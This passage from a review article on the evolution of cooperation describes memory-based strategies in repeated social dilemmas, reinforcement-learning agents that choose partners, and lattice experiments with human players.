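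The replacement matches tit-for-two-tats only against this particular X. Against an agent that always defects, tit-for-two-tats soon stops cooperating, while the replacement cooperates in half of all rounds. Against an agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, tit-for-two-tats always cooperates, while the replacement cooperates in only three quarters of rounds. In a population, an agent meets different opponents, and there may be no single short-memory strategy that matches a long-memory strategy against all of them.

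Press and Dyson also discovered that a player with a one-round memory can use "zero-determinant" strategies, which force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' scores whatever the other player does. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player who cooperates with probabilities (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) always earns three times as much above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 as its partner does. The partner's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives the extortionist about 3.73 per round and the partner 1.91. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of one instead of three.

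Extortionists win individual contests, but extortion does not spread easily because they do badly once they become common. When two such extortionists meet, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Each therefore earns 1, whereas two cooperators each earn 3.

Having more strategies to choose from can also put a player at a disadvantage. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) let players in the repeated donation game search different sets of strategies. Players limited to simpler strategies often earned more than those with a larger set, but everyone did best when all players used the larger set. Choosing how much to remember can therefore become a social dilemma.

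### Small groups and long memories

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, studied how memory affects which strategies evolve. They noted that a memory-1 strategy that resists every memory-1 invader also resists every invader with a longer memory. Because this does not establish how often such strategies arise or how long they last, they estimated the chance that a randomly drawn cooperative strategy can resist every non-cooperative invader, and compared it with the corresponding chance for strategies that lead to mutual defection.

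Stewart and Plotkin's agents play a repeated public goods game in groups of n, in a population without a network. A cooperator pays C to produce a benefit B, which the whole group shares equally. Each strategy depends on how often the agent and its opponents cooperated over the last m rounds. In simulations, Stewart and Plotkin drew a million strategies of each type and tested each against 100,000 random mutants.

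Longer memory increased the share of cooperative strategies that resisted invasion, relative to defecting ones, and larger groups reduced it. Memory helps because it lets an agent punish rare deviations. This punishment hurts a defector among cooperators a great deal but makes little difference to a cooperator among defectors, who defect anyway. Larger groups weaken the effect because punishment has less influence on any one opponent and contributors get back less of what they put in.

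In a further simulation, agents could also inherit changes in memory length. A population of ten started with one-round memories, with C = 1 and B = 1.2. In groups of two, a contributor gets back 0.6 and its partner gains 0.6, so the game is equivalent to a donation game with a benefit 1.5 times the cost. Defectors dominated at first, but memory lengthened over time and cooperators replaced them. The average payoff rose five- to tenfold. When all ten agents played in a single group, memory had reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation.

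Longer memory evolved even though it gives no advantage against a strategy that resists all invaders. Chance can replace such a strategy with one that behaves the same way but is easier to invade, and agents with longer memories are better at invading these populations. When memory carried a penalty, an intermediate length evolved in groups of two, and cooperation still increased.

### Punishing for longer

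Stewart and Plotkin measured how many successful strategies there are, but did not describe them in a simple form. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, started from three properties a good strategy should have. It should keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, return to cooperation within k rounds of an error, and defect for at least k rounds after a partner exploits it.

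They proved that any strategy with all three properties is equivalent to what they call an all-or-none strategy. An agent using it cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or everyone defected. With k = 1 this is win-stay, lose-shift, the only memory-1 strategy with all three properties.

With longer memory, punishment can last longer, so cooperation becomes stable at a lower benefit. A player who defects once saves c and then loses b − c in each of the k rounds of mutual defection that follow. Defecting therefore does not pay if k(b − c) is at least c, or

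b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k

The threshold benefit-to-cost ratio is 2 with one round of punishment, 1.5 with two and 1.2 with five. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulation, the ratio in a group of two was 1.5. That is too low for win-stay, lose-shift but just enough for two rounds of punishment, which may be one reason cooperation there required longer memories.

Hilbe and colleagues also tested all 65,536 deterministic memory-2 strategies, with an error rate of 1 per cent and benefits of up to ten times the cost. Eleven were stable and led to full cooperation. Of these, four were equivalent to all-or-none strategies with two rounds of punishment, four to win-stay, lose-shift, and three to a version of win-stay, lose-shift that waits one round before punishing. But 15 strategies that led to mutual defection were also stable, so a longer memory allows cooperation but does not guarantee it.

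What agents remember matters, as well as how long they remember it. IST Austria's *Evolution of cooperation through longer memory*, a press release on the same work, reports that longer memory did not increase cooperation when players remembered only how often others had cooperated, but not in which rounds. Stewart and Plotkin's players also remembered only counts, but they counted their own and their opponents' moves separately, which may explain why longer memory helped them.

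In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) studied strategies that ignore the agent's own moves. They looked for "partner" strategies, which never defect first and give the other player no reason to do anything but cooperate. They found that for a counting strategy in the donation game to be a partner, each defection by the other player in the last n rounds must lower the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb).

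With a memory of one round, generous tit-for-tat can forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b, or two thirds when b = 3 and c = 1. For the same values, an agent with a memory of two rounds may cooperate with probability up to 5/6 after one defection and up to 2/3 after two. Tit-for-two-tats exceeds the 5/6 limit because it always cooperates after a single defection. An opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting would earn 2.5 per round against it, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

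Evolution strongly favoured partner strategies in simulations with memories of up to three rounds. According to *New publication*, a post on Glynatsi's website, longer memory favoured them more, but much less so if agents could only count.

### Reciprocity on a network

None of these studies places agents on a network. Sun, Su and Wang (2025) combined remembered moves with the theory of copying on networks in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*. In their model, each agent uses the same strategy towards all its neighbours but plays a separate repeated donation game with each one, and it averages its payoffs over these games. Agents copy each other's strategies by a form of death–birth updating, but occasionally one tries a random strategy instead.

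The strategies may be anything from unconditional defection to complicated responses, so it is no longer enough to ask whether cooperators replace defectors. Sun and colleagues instead count cooperation as successful if agents cooperate in more than half of all moves in the long run. With weak selection and very rare experimentation, this happens when b/c is above

(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L)

τ is the critical ratio of the same network when each pair plays only once. For regular networks, τ = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), the formula of Taylor and colleagues. L depends only on the strategy set, the continuation probability and the error rate. If L is infinite, repetition has no effect and the critical ratio is τ. If L is finite and greater than 1, repetition helps, and a smaller L helps more.

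For games that never end and contain no errors, L is 5 when agents choose among the deterministic reactive-1 strategies and 529/239 (about 2.2) when they choose among the memory-1 strategies. The table gives the resulting critical ratios for 50 agents.

| Neighbours (k) | Single game (τ) | Reactive-1 strategies | Memory-1 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
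| 30 | −144 (impossible) | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 49 (everyone) | −49 (impossible) | 5.5 | 2.3 |

With single games, increasing the number of neighbours from four to ten more than triples the critical ratio, and with 30 neighbours no benefit is large enough to support cooperation. With memory-1 strategies, the ratio rises only from 1.6 to 2.2 over the same range. Sparse networks still help, but agents in dense networks can cooperate too. Sun and colleagues confirmed the thresholds by simulation for 50 agents with average degrees of 10 and 30, on random regular and scale-free networks.

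### Why density matters less

Each critical ratio x can be rewritten as a weight, w = (x + 1)/(x − 1), to show why density matters so much less. If payoffs from meeting one's own kind count w times as much as payoffs from meeting the other kind, a cooperator scores w(b − c) − c and a defector scores b, so cooperation wins if b/c is above (w + 1)/(w − 1). The weight therefore measures how strongly a network groups cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors. If w is 1 or less, cooperation cannot win in single games, however large the benefit.

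In the formula of Sun and colleagues, the weight of the network is multiplied by the weight of the strategy set to give their combined weight. With 50 agents, the network's weight is 1.56 when each agent has four neighbours, 1.13 with ten and 0.99 with thirty. In single games, the small drop from 1.13 to 0.99 makes cooperation impossible. Memory-1 strategies multiply all three weights by 2.65, giving 4.1, 3.0 and 2.6. These are all well above 1, so a change in density has much less effect.

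The weight for reactive-1 strategies can be worked out by hand because there are only eight of them, including the choice of first move, which matters in games without errors. For each strategy, let s be the share of rounds in which it cooperates with a copy of itself. Let e be its net giving, which is its own cooperation rate minus its partner's, summed over all eight possible partners.

| Response to the partner's last move | First move | s | e |
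|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | either | 1 | 4 |
| Always defect | either | 0 | −4 |
| Copy it (tit-for-tat) | cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Copy it | defect | 0 | 0 |
| Do the opposite | cooperate | 1/2 | 1 |
| Do the opposite | defect | 1/2 | −1 |

Under weak selection, the weight of the set is

(8 × the sum of s² − the square of the sum of s) / (the sum of s × e)

The numerator, 8 × 3.5 − 4² = 12, is large when strategies differ widely in how much they cooperate with their own kind. The denominator, 8, is large when the strategies that cooperate most with their own kind also give more than they receive from others. The weight is 12/8 = 1.5, which corresponds to L = 5. Tit-for-tat raises the weight because it cooperates fully with its own kind but gives no more than it receives.

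### Errors and short relationships

The same calculation shows why errors are so damaging. Sun and colleagues found that any error makes L infinite for deterministic reactive-1 strategies, so repetition no longer helps. Even when errors are rare, the first move stops mattering in the long run, so both versions of tit-for-tat cooperate with their own kind in half of all rounds. The numerator falls from 12 to 8, the weight becomes 1, and the critical ratio returns to τ.

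Deterministic memory-1 strategies withstand a few errors, but frequent errors make L negative, and repetition then makes cooperation harder. For example, if L were −20, the critical ratio for 50 agents with four neighbours would rise from 4.6 to 5.9. If strategies can include probabilities between 0 and 1, L rises steadily with the error rate, so the benefit of repetition shrinks gradually.

In endless games without errors, longer memory reduced L, and so made cooperation easier, for both memory-n and reactive-n strategies. In these games, memory-n strategies always did better than reactive-n strategies of the same length. When games were likely to end soon, shorter memories did better because agents had too little history to use. Reactive strategies did better than memory-n strategies in short games or when errors were common. Sun and colleagues found that deterministic strategies generally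 supported cooperation better than probabilistic ones.

Sun and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that long memory offers no advantage. The result is consistent with Press and Dyson's proof, because the proof concerns the scores of two particular players, while L depends on how all the strategies in a set perform against each other and against copies of themselves.

Passing one of these low thresholds does not mean that most agents cooperate, because selection is weak and the share of cooperative moves stays close to one half on either side. The model also assumes that agents can keep a separate record for every neighbour with no loss of payoff. An agent with 30 neighbours must remember 30 histories, even if each covers only one round. If keeping more records reduced an agent's payoff, sparse networks would regain some of their advantage.

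### A memory-two strategy found by training

Sun and colleagues' theory covers whole sets of strategies, while other research looks for individual strategies that do well. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for one with Q-learning in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*. Their agents remember two rounds and play 20-round games with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The agents train against each other and against "mentors" that play well-known strategies. Each agent's reward depends on its own payoff and on how far it outscores its opponents.

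The training produced a strategy that Su and colleagues call memory-two bilateral reciprocity. They summarise it in three rules:

- If the agent cooperated in the first round and its opponent defected, it cooperates again in the second round.
- If both players defected in each of the last two rounds, it cooperates.
- Otherwise it copies the opponent's last move.

If two such agents start with different moves, both cooperate from the second round on, whereas two tit-for-tat players would keep alternating between cooperation and defection. If both start by defecting, they start cooperating in the third round, while tit-for-tat players would defect forever.

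The agent cooperates once every three rounds with an opponent that always defects, so the opponent earns (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 2.33 per round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. In the donation game, the opponent would earn b/3 per round, so always defecting earns no more than mutual cooperation if b is at least 1.5 times c. This is the same threshold as for two rounds of all-or-none punishment.

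Su and colleagues then had the strategy compete against 15 others, including generous tit-for-tat and eight zero-determinant strategies, in a population of copying agents. It took over, and the average payoff was 2.94 out of a possible 3, compared with 2.90 without it. The improvement was larger in a population of about 50, where generous tit-for-tat raised the average from 1.78 to 2.44 and the new strategy raised it to 2.94.

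In the prisoner's dilemma, the strategy came to dominate a population of 10,000 agents whether every agent was linked to every other or they were on a square lattice or a scale-free network with an average of four links. Sparse links were therefore not needed for cooperation to win, and they slowed its spread because strategies take longer to reach distant agents.

The strategy treats a first defection specially only in the second round. If one of two such agents defects by accident later, they take turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do, until another accident lets them return to cooperation. In tests, the strategy still led when agents made errors in 1 per cent of moves, but at 5 per cent it shared the population with generous tit-for-tat. It also lost its advantage in versions of the snowdrift game where taking turns yields higher rewards than mutual cooperation, because it settles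 on cooperating every time.

It also succeeds partly because it was trained for short games. How quickly two players start to cooperate matters a great deal over 20 rounds but very little over 1,000. In games of 1,000 rounds, the strategy took over in about 90 per cent of runs, and generous tit-for-tat won the rest.

### Reward learners with longer move records

Su and colleagues used learning to discover a strategy that other agents could then copy. Agents that learn throughout the game without copying do not always benefit from a longer record of moves. Wang, Li and Ma (in the journal *Chaos*) compared reinforcement learners that remember both players' moves, only the partner's moves, or only how often the partner cooperated.

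Longer memory increased cooperation among learners that remembered both players' moves and reduced it among those that remembered only their partner's. Learners that remembered both players' moves also cooperated more overall. A long memory did less harm when learners counted their partner's cooperative moves instead of remembering their order. Wang, Li and Ma found that learners maintained cooperation by cooperating with cooperators and retaliating against defectors.

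Longer memory probably harms learners that ignore their own moves because they cannot tell whether a partner's defection was unprovoked or retaliation for something they did. Remembering more of the partner's moves does not resolve this, but it does add more situations to learn about. The number of situations alone does not explain the harm, since the learners with the largest tables benefited from longer memory. With a memory of three rounds, a Q-learner that records both players' moves needs 128 table entries, one that records only its partner's needs 16, and one that keeps only a count needs 8.

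Pairs of Q-learners with one-round memories differed in the same way. Ding and colleagues' learners saw both moves and could sustain cooperation, but learners that saw only their partner's move could not. Among copying agents, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that longer memory helps even strategies that ignore the agent's own moves, if games are long and free of errors. A copying agent adopts a complete strategy from a neighbour, whereas a reward learner must learn its response to each history from its own experience.

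## Choosing partners from experience

An agent that remembers how a partner behaved can copy that behavior, stop playing that partner, or look for a better one. Its links then depend on its memory, and a population in which everyone could meet everyone may become a sparse network where cooperators mostly play each other.

### How choice changes the game

In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) studied agents that copy each other while their links form and break. If links change much faster than behaviour, choosing partners has the same effect as changing the payoffs in a well-mixed population.

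Suppose two cooperators are linked for a share p of the time, and a cooperator and a defector for a smaller share q. In the donation game, a cooperator then earns an average of p(b − c) per round from each other cooperator in the population, while a defector earns qb from each cooperator. Once cooperators are common, cooperating earns more than defecting if p/q is above b/(b − c), which is 1.5 for b = 3 and c = 1. A lone cooperator among defectors still loses an average of qc per round to each of them, so cooperation can sustain itself but has trouble getting started.

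*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) proves a related result for agents that learn from rewards. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it raises when cooperating has brought more reward than defecting. Agents play the donation game, with c added to every payoff, for a fixed number of rounds. Under the "out-for-tat" rule, a pair stays together only if both cooperated; otherwise the agent draws a new partner at random.

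Suppose there are two rounds. Let μ be the average probability of cooperating in the population and V the variance of that probability across agents.

- An agent that defects in the first round gets a random new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average.
- An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too. Agents that often cooperate are more likely to pass this test, so the second-round partner cooperates with probability μ + V on average.

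Cooperating first therefore brings an extra bV in the second round. Cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds, so learning increases cooperation if bV is greater than 2c. If half the agents cooperate 90 per cent of the time and half 10 per cent, V is 0.16 and b must be more than 12.5 times c. The variance V cannot exceed 0.25, so b must be more than 8 times c. The paper gives 4 instead of 8, which does not follow from its own condition. In longer games, a smaller b is enough.

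If all agents are alike, V is zero and a partner who would otherwise be worth keeping is no better than a stranger. Keeping a partner only after mutual defection works equally well in the two-round game, because it keeps defectors paired with each other. Always staying and always switching both lead to full defection.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In simulations with b = 3 and c = 0.1, the population started with bV at about 0.15, below the required 0.2, and still split into cooperating and defecting groups. Chance differences in what agents experienced probably increased the variance. When all agents started with a probability of 0.5, a cooperating group formed only at higher learning rates, because agents that react strongly to single rewards soon diverge from one another. Pairs of Q-learners, by contrast, need a low learning rate to keep cooperating.

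### Learning to pick cooperators

Russell and colleagues fix the rule for staying, but agents can also learn whom to choose. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) gave each Q-learner two neural networks, one for picking a partner and one for choosing a move. In every round, each agent picks a partner, who cannot refuse, and the two play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Agents see only the last move of each other agent.

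When the simulation paired agents at random, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose, their behaviour changed in stages:

1. At first, agents chose partners poorly and nearly all learned to defect.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents retaliated against partners with a record of defection, and exploitation fell.
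4. By about 10,000 episodes, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90 per cent of the agents picked had cooperated in their last game. After 15,000 episodes, most agents played tit-for-tat.

Partner choice helps cooperators because it brings them more games. Among tit-for-tat players, a cooperator picked by one other agent each round plays two games and earns 6. A defector that nobody picks plays only the game it starts, and earns 1 because its partner sees its past defection and retaliates. Cooperators also benefit because no payoff is negative, so an exploited agent loses nothing when a defector picks it. In the donation game, it would lose c each time.

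After a tit-for-tat player punishes a defector, its last move is a defection, so others are less likely to pick it. Unconditional cooperators avoid this problem and earned the most once tit-for-tat players had become common, although they depended on those players to limit exploitation.

With a higher exploration rate, agents passed through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end. When the rate was too low, they did not reach the cooperative stage even in twice as many episodes.

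### The freedom to leave and the skill of leaving

Partner selection combines an opportunity to avoid a partner with a learned rule for when to use it. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) separates the two in a model with only two agents. Each agent has one neural network that decides whether to connect and another that decides whether to cooperate. If both agents want to connect, they play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1; otherwise both earn 0.

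Ueshima and colleagues then held part of one agent's behaviour fixed and let everything else change through learning. They ran each combination 15 times, for 200,000 episodes of 10 rounds.

| What one agent always does | Agents can never rewire | Every second round | Every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | defection | defection | defection |
| Cooperates | cooperation collapses | cooperation collapses | cooperation falls, then recovers |
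| Plays tit-for-tat | mostly cooperation | mostly cooperation, but slower | fast and lasting cooperation |
| Connects only after the partner cooperates | defection | defection | defection |

The agent that always cooperated learned ostracism, which here means connecting to cooperators and leaving defectors. When it could rewire in every round, it tried to connect 63.4 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 39.9 per cent of the time after a defection. When it could rewire only every second round, the figures were 32.7 and 28.5 per cent, so it hardly distinguished cooperators from defectors. Tit-for-tat players tried to connect more than 80 per cent of the time in either case. They can already punish a defector by defecting, so they have less reason to stop playing with one.

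Ueshima and colleagues tested whether the option to disconnect was enough by stopping both agents from learning when to connect. The agents then connected at random, played in only about a quarter of rounds and almost never cooperated. They did worse than agents that could not disconnect. Rewiring therefore helps in this model because agents learn whom to leave.

On average, though, the ostracism looks too weak to explain the recovery. A partner that always wants to connect would earn 0.399 × 2 = 0.80 per round by defecting and 0.634 × 1 = 0.63 by cooperating. Cooperating would earn more only if the locked agent accepted a cooperator more than twice as often as a defector. The averages probably mix runs in which the locked agent became much stricter with runs in which it did not.

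The last row of the table fits the condition of Russell and colleagues. An agent that shuns defectors but can defect itself soon learns to defect, and then neither agent has a cooperator to connect to. With only two agents, an agent that leaves a defector also has nobody else to play, whereas in a larger population it can find another partner.

### Choosing among neighbours on a lattice

*Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Tianyu Ren and Xiao-Jun Zeng (2024), applies the two-network design to 900 agents on a square lattice. In every round, one Q-network chooses between cooperating and defecting, and the agent makes the same move against everyone. The other chooses which of the four neighbours to play, and two neighbours play only if they choose each other. Both networks receive the neighbours' moves from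 the last few rounds. The payoffs are R = 1 and S = P = 0, and T varies.

Almost all learners that could choose their neighbours and had a record of four rounds cooperated up to T = 1.2. In the comparison model, agents remembered payoffs over the same period but copied their neighbours and could not choose among them, and only 54 per cent cooperated at T = 1.1. Learners that could not choose their neighbours reached 99 per cent cooperation at T = 1.1, so the advantage over imitation does not depend on choice at that level. At T = 1.2, their cooperation fell to 18 per cent, while learners that could choose stayed at 98 per cent.

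Longer experience made cooperation much more robust. The table shows the share of all neighbouring pairs in which both agents cooperated.

| Temptation T | 1 round remembered | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 52% | 87% | 98% |
| 1.22 | 13% | 61% | 97% |
| 1.24 | 1% | 27% | 63% |
| 1.26 | 2% | 1% | 57% |

Remembering more rounds also made agents better at choosing partners, but only when the temptation to defect (T) was low. At T = 1.2, when agents remembered one round, an average of 86 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours and 77 per cent of a defector's wanted to play with it. When they remembered four rounds, the figures were 90 and 55 per cent. At T = 1.26, the longer memory raised the figure from 61 to 85 per cent for cooperators and from 53 to 80 per cent for defectors. Agents became more willing to play with everyone, so defectors also got more games.

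The learners seem to seek out cooperators and to be mostly indifferent to defectors, although Ren and Zeng describe them as avoiding defectors. With these payoffs, the learners have no direct reason to avoid a defector, because playing one earns 0 and so does refusing. An agent with no preference would accept about half the time, which is close to the lowest acceptance rates for defectors. Indifference still hurts defectors, because they get fewer games.

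The reward that drives the learning also favours cooperation among cooperators. It is not the payoff itself but

[(n + 1) × own payoff − m × average payoff of the other move] / 5

where n is the number of neighbours making the same move as the agent and m is the number making the other move. The average covers the whole population, so these agents use information that ordinary reward learners lack. At T = 1.2, trained cooperators earned about 3.5 on average and defectors about 1.4. Consider an agent with three cooperating neighbours that plays all four:

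- If it cooperates, its payoff is 3 and its reward is (4 × 3 − 1 × 1.4)/5 = 2.1.
- If it defects, its payoff is 3.6 and its reward is (2 × 3.6 − 3 × 3.5)/5 = −0.7.

When most neighbours cooperate, defecting earns more in the game but gives a much lower reward. With three defecting neighbours, defecting gives the higher reward, so the formula rewards agents for doing what most of their neighbours do. This probably explains some of the learners' advantage over copying agents, and the high cooperation among learners that could not choose partners.

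It is also unclear whether memory of past moves or memory of past payoffs helped, because Ren and Zeng changed both together. The setting that lengthens the record of moves also gives older payoffs more weight in the reward.

### How often agents can rewire

On the lattice, an agent can only choose among its four neighbours. *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) lets agents replace a neighbour with someone new. The main simulations have 50,000 agents on a network with a few hubs and an average of four links per agent. The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = −r.

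Each agent keeps a separate Q-table for every neighbour, so it can cooperate with one and defect against another. After a fixed number of rounds, an agent that cooperated while its neighbour defected can cut the link. It uses another Q-table to make this decision, with the sum of payoffs since the last opportunity to rewire as the reward. After cutting a link, a cooperator looks for a new partner that mostly cooperates, and a defector looks for one that mostly defects. Rewiring therefore groups similar agents together without reducing the number of links.

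Weng and Lee distinguish three regimes, depending on how often agents can rewire:

| Regime | Rounds between opportunities | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 1 | above 90% for most values of r up to about 0.18 |
| Critical | 100 | falls sharply, especially above r = 0.15 |
| Patient | 10,000 | recovers partly, but only when r is small |

An r of 0.18 means that the benefit is about 6.6 times the cost. Cooperators can leave a defector at once in the permissive regime, but in the critical regime they must stay with it for a hundred rounds at a time. Weng and Lee attribute the fall in cooperation to this delay.

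They explain the patient regime by the long record of payoffs agents can gather before deciding. Another explanation is that the network hardly changes, so each link becomes a long game between two learners. The settings α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 favour cooperation in such games. Each agent also knows how many of the two cooperated in the last round, which is all it needs to learn win-stay, lose-shift. The model cannot test these explanations separately, because a single parameter sets both how often agents can rewire and how much experience they have when they do.

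The paper's discussion describes genuine phase transitions between the regimes, but its results section reports no evidence of a sharp one. A comparison at r = 0.18 is also hard to reconcile with the critical regime. Q-learners that looked for cooperators or for similar agents stayed above 80 per cent cooperation at every rewiring interval, although cooperation did dip at 100 rounds among those that replaced a lost partner at random.

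When agents could rewire in every round, they did not need to learn which links to cut. Agents that cut links at random, with probability 0.1, but reconnected only to cooperators also reached almost full cooperation. Their advantage shrank as opportunities to rewire became rarer.

Hubs cooperated fully in the permissive regime, whereas hubs in the fixed networks of Ku and colleagues almost never cooperated. One likely reason is that each agent keeps a separate table for each neighbour. Each table has three states no matter how many links the agent has, so a hub learns about each partner as easily as any other agent does.

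### Whom a longer record helps

A longer record lets an agent overlook an isolated defection, and exploiters can take advantage of this. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, each player keeps a running average of its payoffs from every other player. Players offer games to the partner with the highest average and refuse anyone whose average is below 1.6. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and all averages start at 3.

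With a weight of α = 0.3 on the newest payoff, one defection lowers a cooperator's average payoff from its partner from 3 to 2.1, and the cooperator keeps playing. A second defection in a row lowers the average to 1.47, and the cooperator refuses that partner from then on. But an exploiter that defects only once in every three games keeps the average just above the level that triggers refusal. It earns 3.67 per game, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. With α = 0.6, a single defection lowers the average to 1.2 and ends the relationship.

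A short memory therefore protects cooperators better, but it makes early mistakes permanent. Two players that defect against each other stop playing together after two games at α = 0.6 and after four at α = 0.3. Once they refuse each other, their averages of past rewards from each other stop changing, so neither can find out if the other has started to cooperate. At α = 0.6, some evolving populations of 30 players got stuck for many generations in a state where everyone defected, refused further games and ended up with no partners.

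At α = 0.3, most populations evolved almost full cooperation. In nearly all the others, players defected against each partner about once and then cooperated, which is roughly as much defection as players with this memory tolerate at the start of a relationship.

An exploiter can also use a record of others' past moves to choose whom to exploit. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* tests this with the same 32 learners and payoffs as its random-matching experiment, but lets each agent choose its partner from all the others. Agents see the last 1, 5 or 10 moves of every candidate. Son and colleagues ran each setting 20 times, for 200,000 rounds.

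The length of the record did not significantly affect the final level of mutual cooperation, but it did affect how cooperation developed. With a one-move record, cooperation spread quickly during the first 50,000 rounds and then held. With 5 or 10 moves, cooperation rose at first, but was replaced by exploitation and then by mutual defection. It later recovered, peaking at around 100,000 rounds.

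Son and colleagues explain the delay by what an exploiter can learn from the record. An unconditional cooperator has cooperated in nearly all its games, while a retaliator has some defections on its record from punishing others. Suppose, for illustration, that unconditional cooperators cooperate in 97.5 per cent of games, because they sometimes explore, and retaliators in 80 per cent. If the two types are equally common and moves are independent, an exploiter that picks agents with a spotless record will find:

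| Moves on record | Unconditional cooperators with a spotless record | Retaliators with a spotless record | Chance that the target is an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 80% | 55% |
| 5 | 88% | 33% | 73% |
| 10 | 78% | 11% | 88% |

When each agent's record shows only its last move, the exploiter does little better than chance at finding a victim and often meets retaliation. When the record shows ten moves, the exploiter usually finds a victim, and it can pick another when that one learns to retaliate. Cooperation recovers once most of the agents with cooperative records have learned to retaliate.

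A cooperator needs much less information to choose a partner. An agent that always defects, apart from exploring at the same rate, will have cooperated on its last move only 2.5 per cent of the time, so seeing that one move is nearly enough to avoid it. A longer record mainly helps to tell unconditional cooperators from retaliators, which matters most to exploiters. It could also help cooperators by showing that a retaliator whose last move was a defection usually cooperates, which would reduce the disadvantage of punishing that Anastassacos and colleagues observed. The equal final levels suggest that any such gain was small or that other effects cancelled it out.

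Showing agents who their opponent was reduced cooperation when the record of past moves was short. When Son and colleagues added each opponent's identity to a one-move record, mutual cooperation rose to about 0.4 early on, then declined and ended below 0.3. With records of 5 or 10 moves, it ended above 0.5, and the confidence intervals overlapped with those for agents that did not see identities.

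Their explanation is that seeing identities makes learning harder for cooperators than for defectors. Agents rarely choose defectors, so a defector mostly plays partners it chose itself and only has to learn to defect against them. Many agents choose cooperators, so a cooperator must learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. If it couldn't see identities, it could learn one response to every agent with a defection on record. With a longer record, agents have more information than an opponent's identity, so they learn responses that work against many opponents.

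This does not contradict the finding that agents do well when they remember each neighbour's moves separately. That is direct reciprocity, in which an agent knows what a particular partner did to it, whereas here it knows who the partner is but the partner's recorded moves may have been against anyone.

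## Tests with people and with language-model agents

To test these models, researchers link people through a virtual network and pay them according to their scores in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player uses the same move against all neighbours, as in most lattice models. In a control version, players get new neighbours after every round, so they have the same number of neighbours but clusters of cooperators cannot last. If network reciprocity works among people, they should cooperate more when their neighbours stay the same.

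### Sixteen students on a small lattice

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues tested 400 biology students at three German universities for *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010). Groups of 16 played 25 rounds on a four-by-four lattice with opposite edges joined. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other 10. In each game, players earned 30 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. These payoffs match a donation game with a benefit of 30 cents and a cost of 10, plus a fixed 10 cents per player per game.

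Cooperation started at about 70 per cent in both versions and then declined, with no significant difference between them. There was little theoretical reason to expect a difference, because the benefit was only three times the cost. The rule b/c > k requires a ratio above 4 for four neighbours, and the form of the rule for small populations requires a ratio above 7 for 16 players.

The students' choices also differed from those of copying agents. At first, 62 per cent of their moves matched those of the highest scorer among themselves and their neighbours, and this share grew over time. These matches do not necessarily mean that the students were copying, although the review by Zheng and colleagues cites the 62 per cent figure as support for imitation. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data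 and found that the highest scorer was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. When they assigned players random neighbourhoods, the share of matches was only slightly lower than with the real ones, though the difference was significant.

People also switched to moves that none of their neighbours had made. A cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, and a defector surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. If a cooperator and its four cooperating neighbours each switch independently 28 per cent of the time, all five will cooperate again in the next round only 19 per cent of the time. Grujić and colleagues simulated agents with the updating rules they had fitted to the students, and fixed neighbours did not increase cooperation even on much larger lattices. Fixed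 and changing neighbours led to very different results only when they removed the random switching from the imitation rule.

### A lattice and a network with hubs

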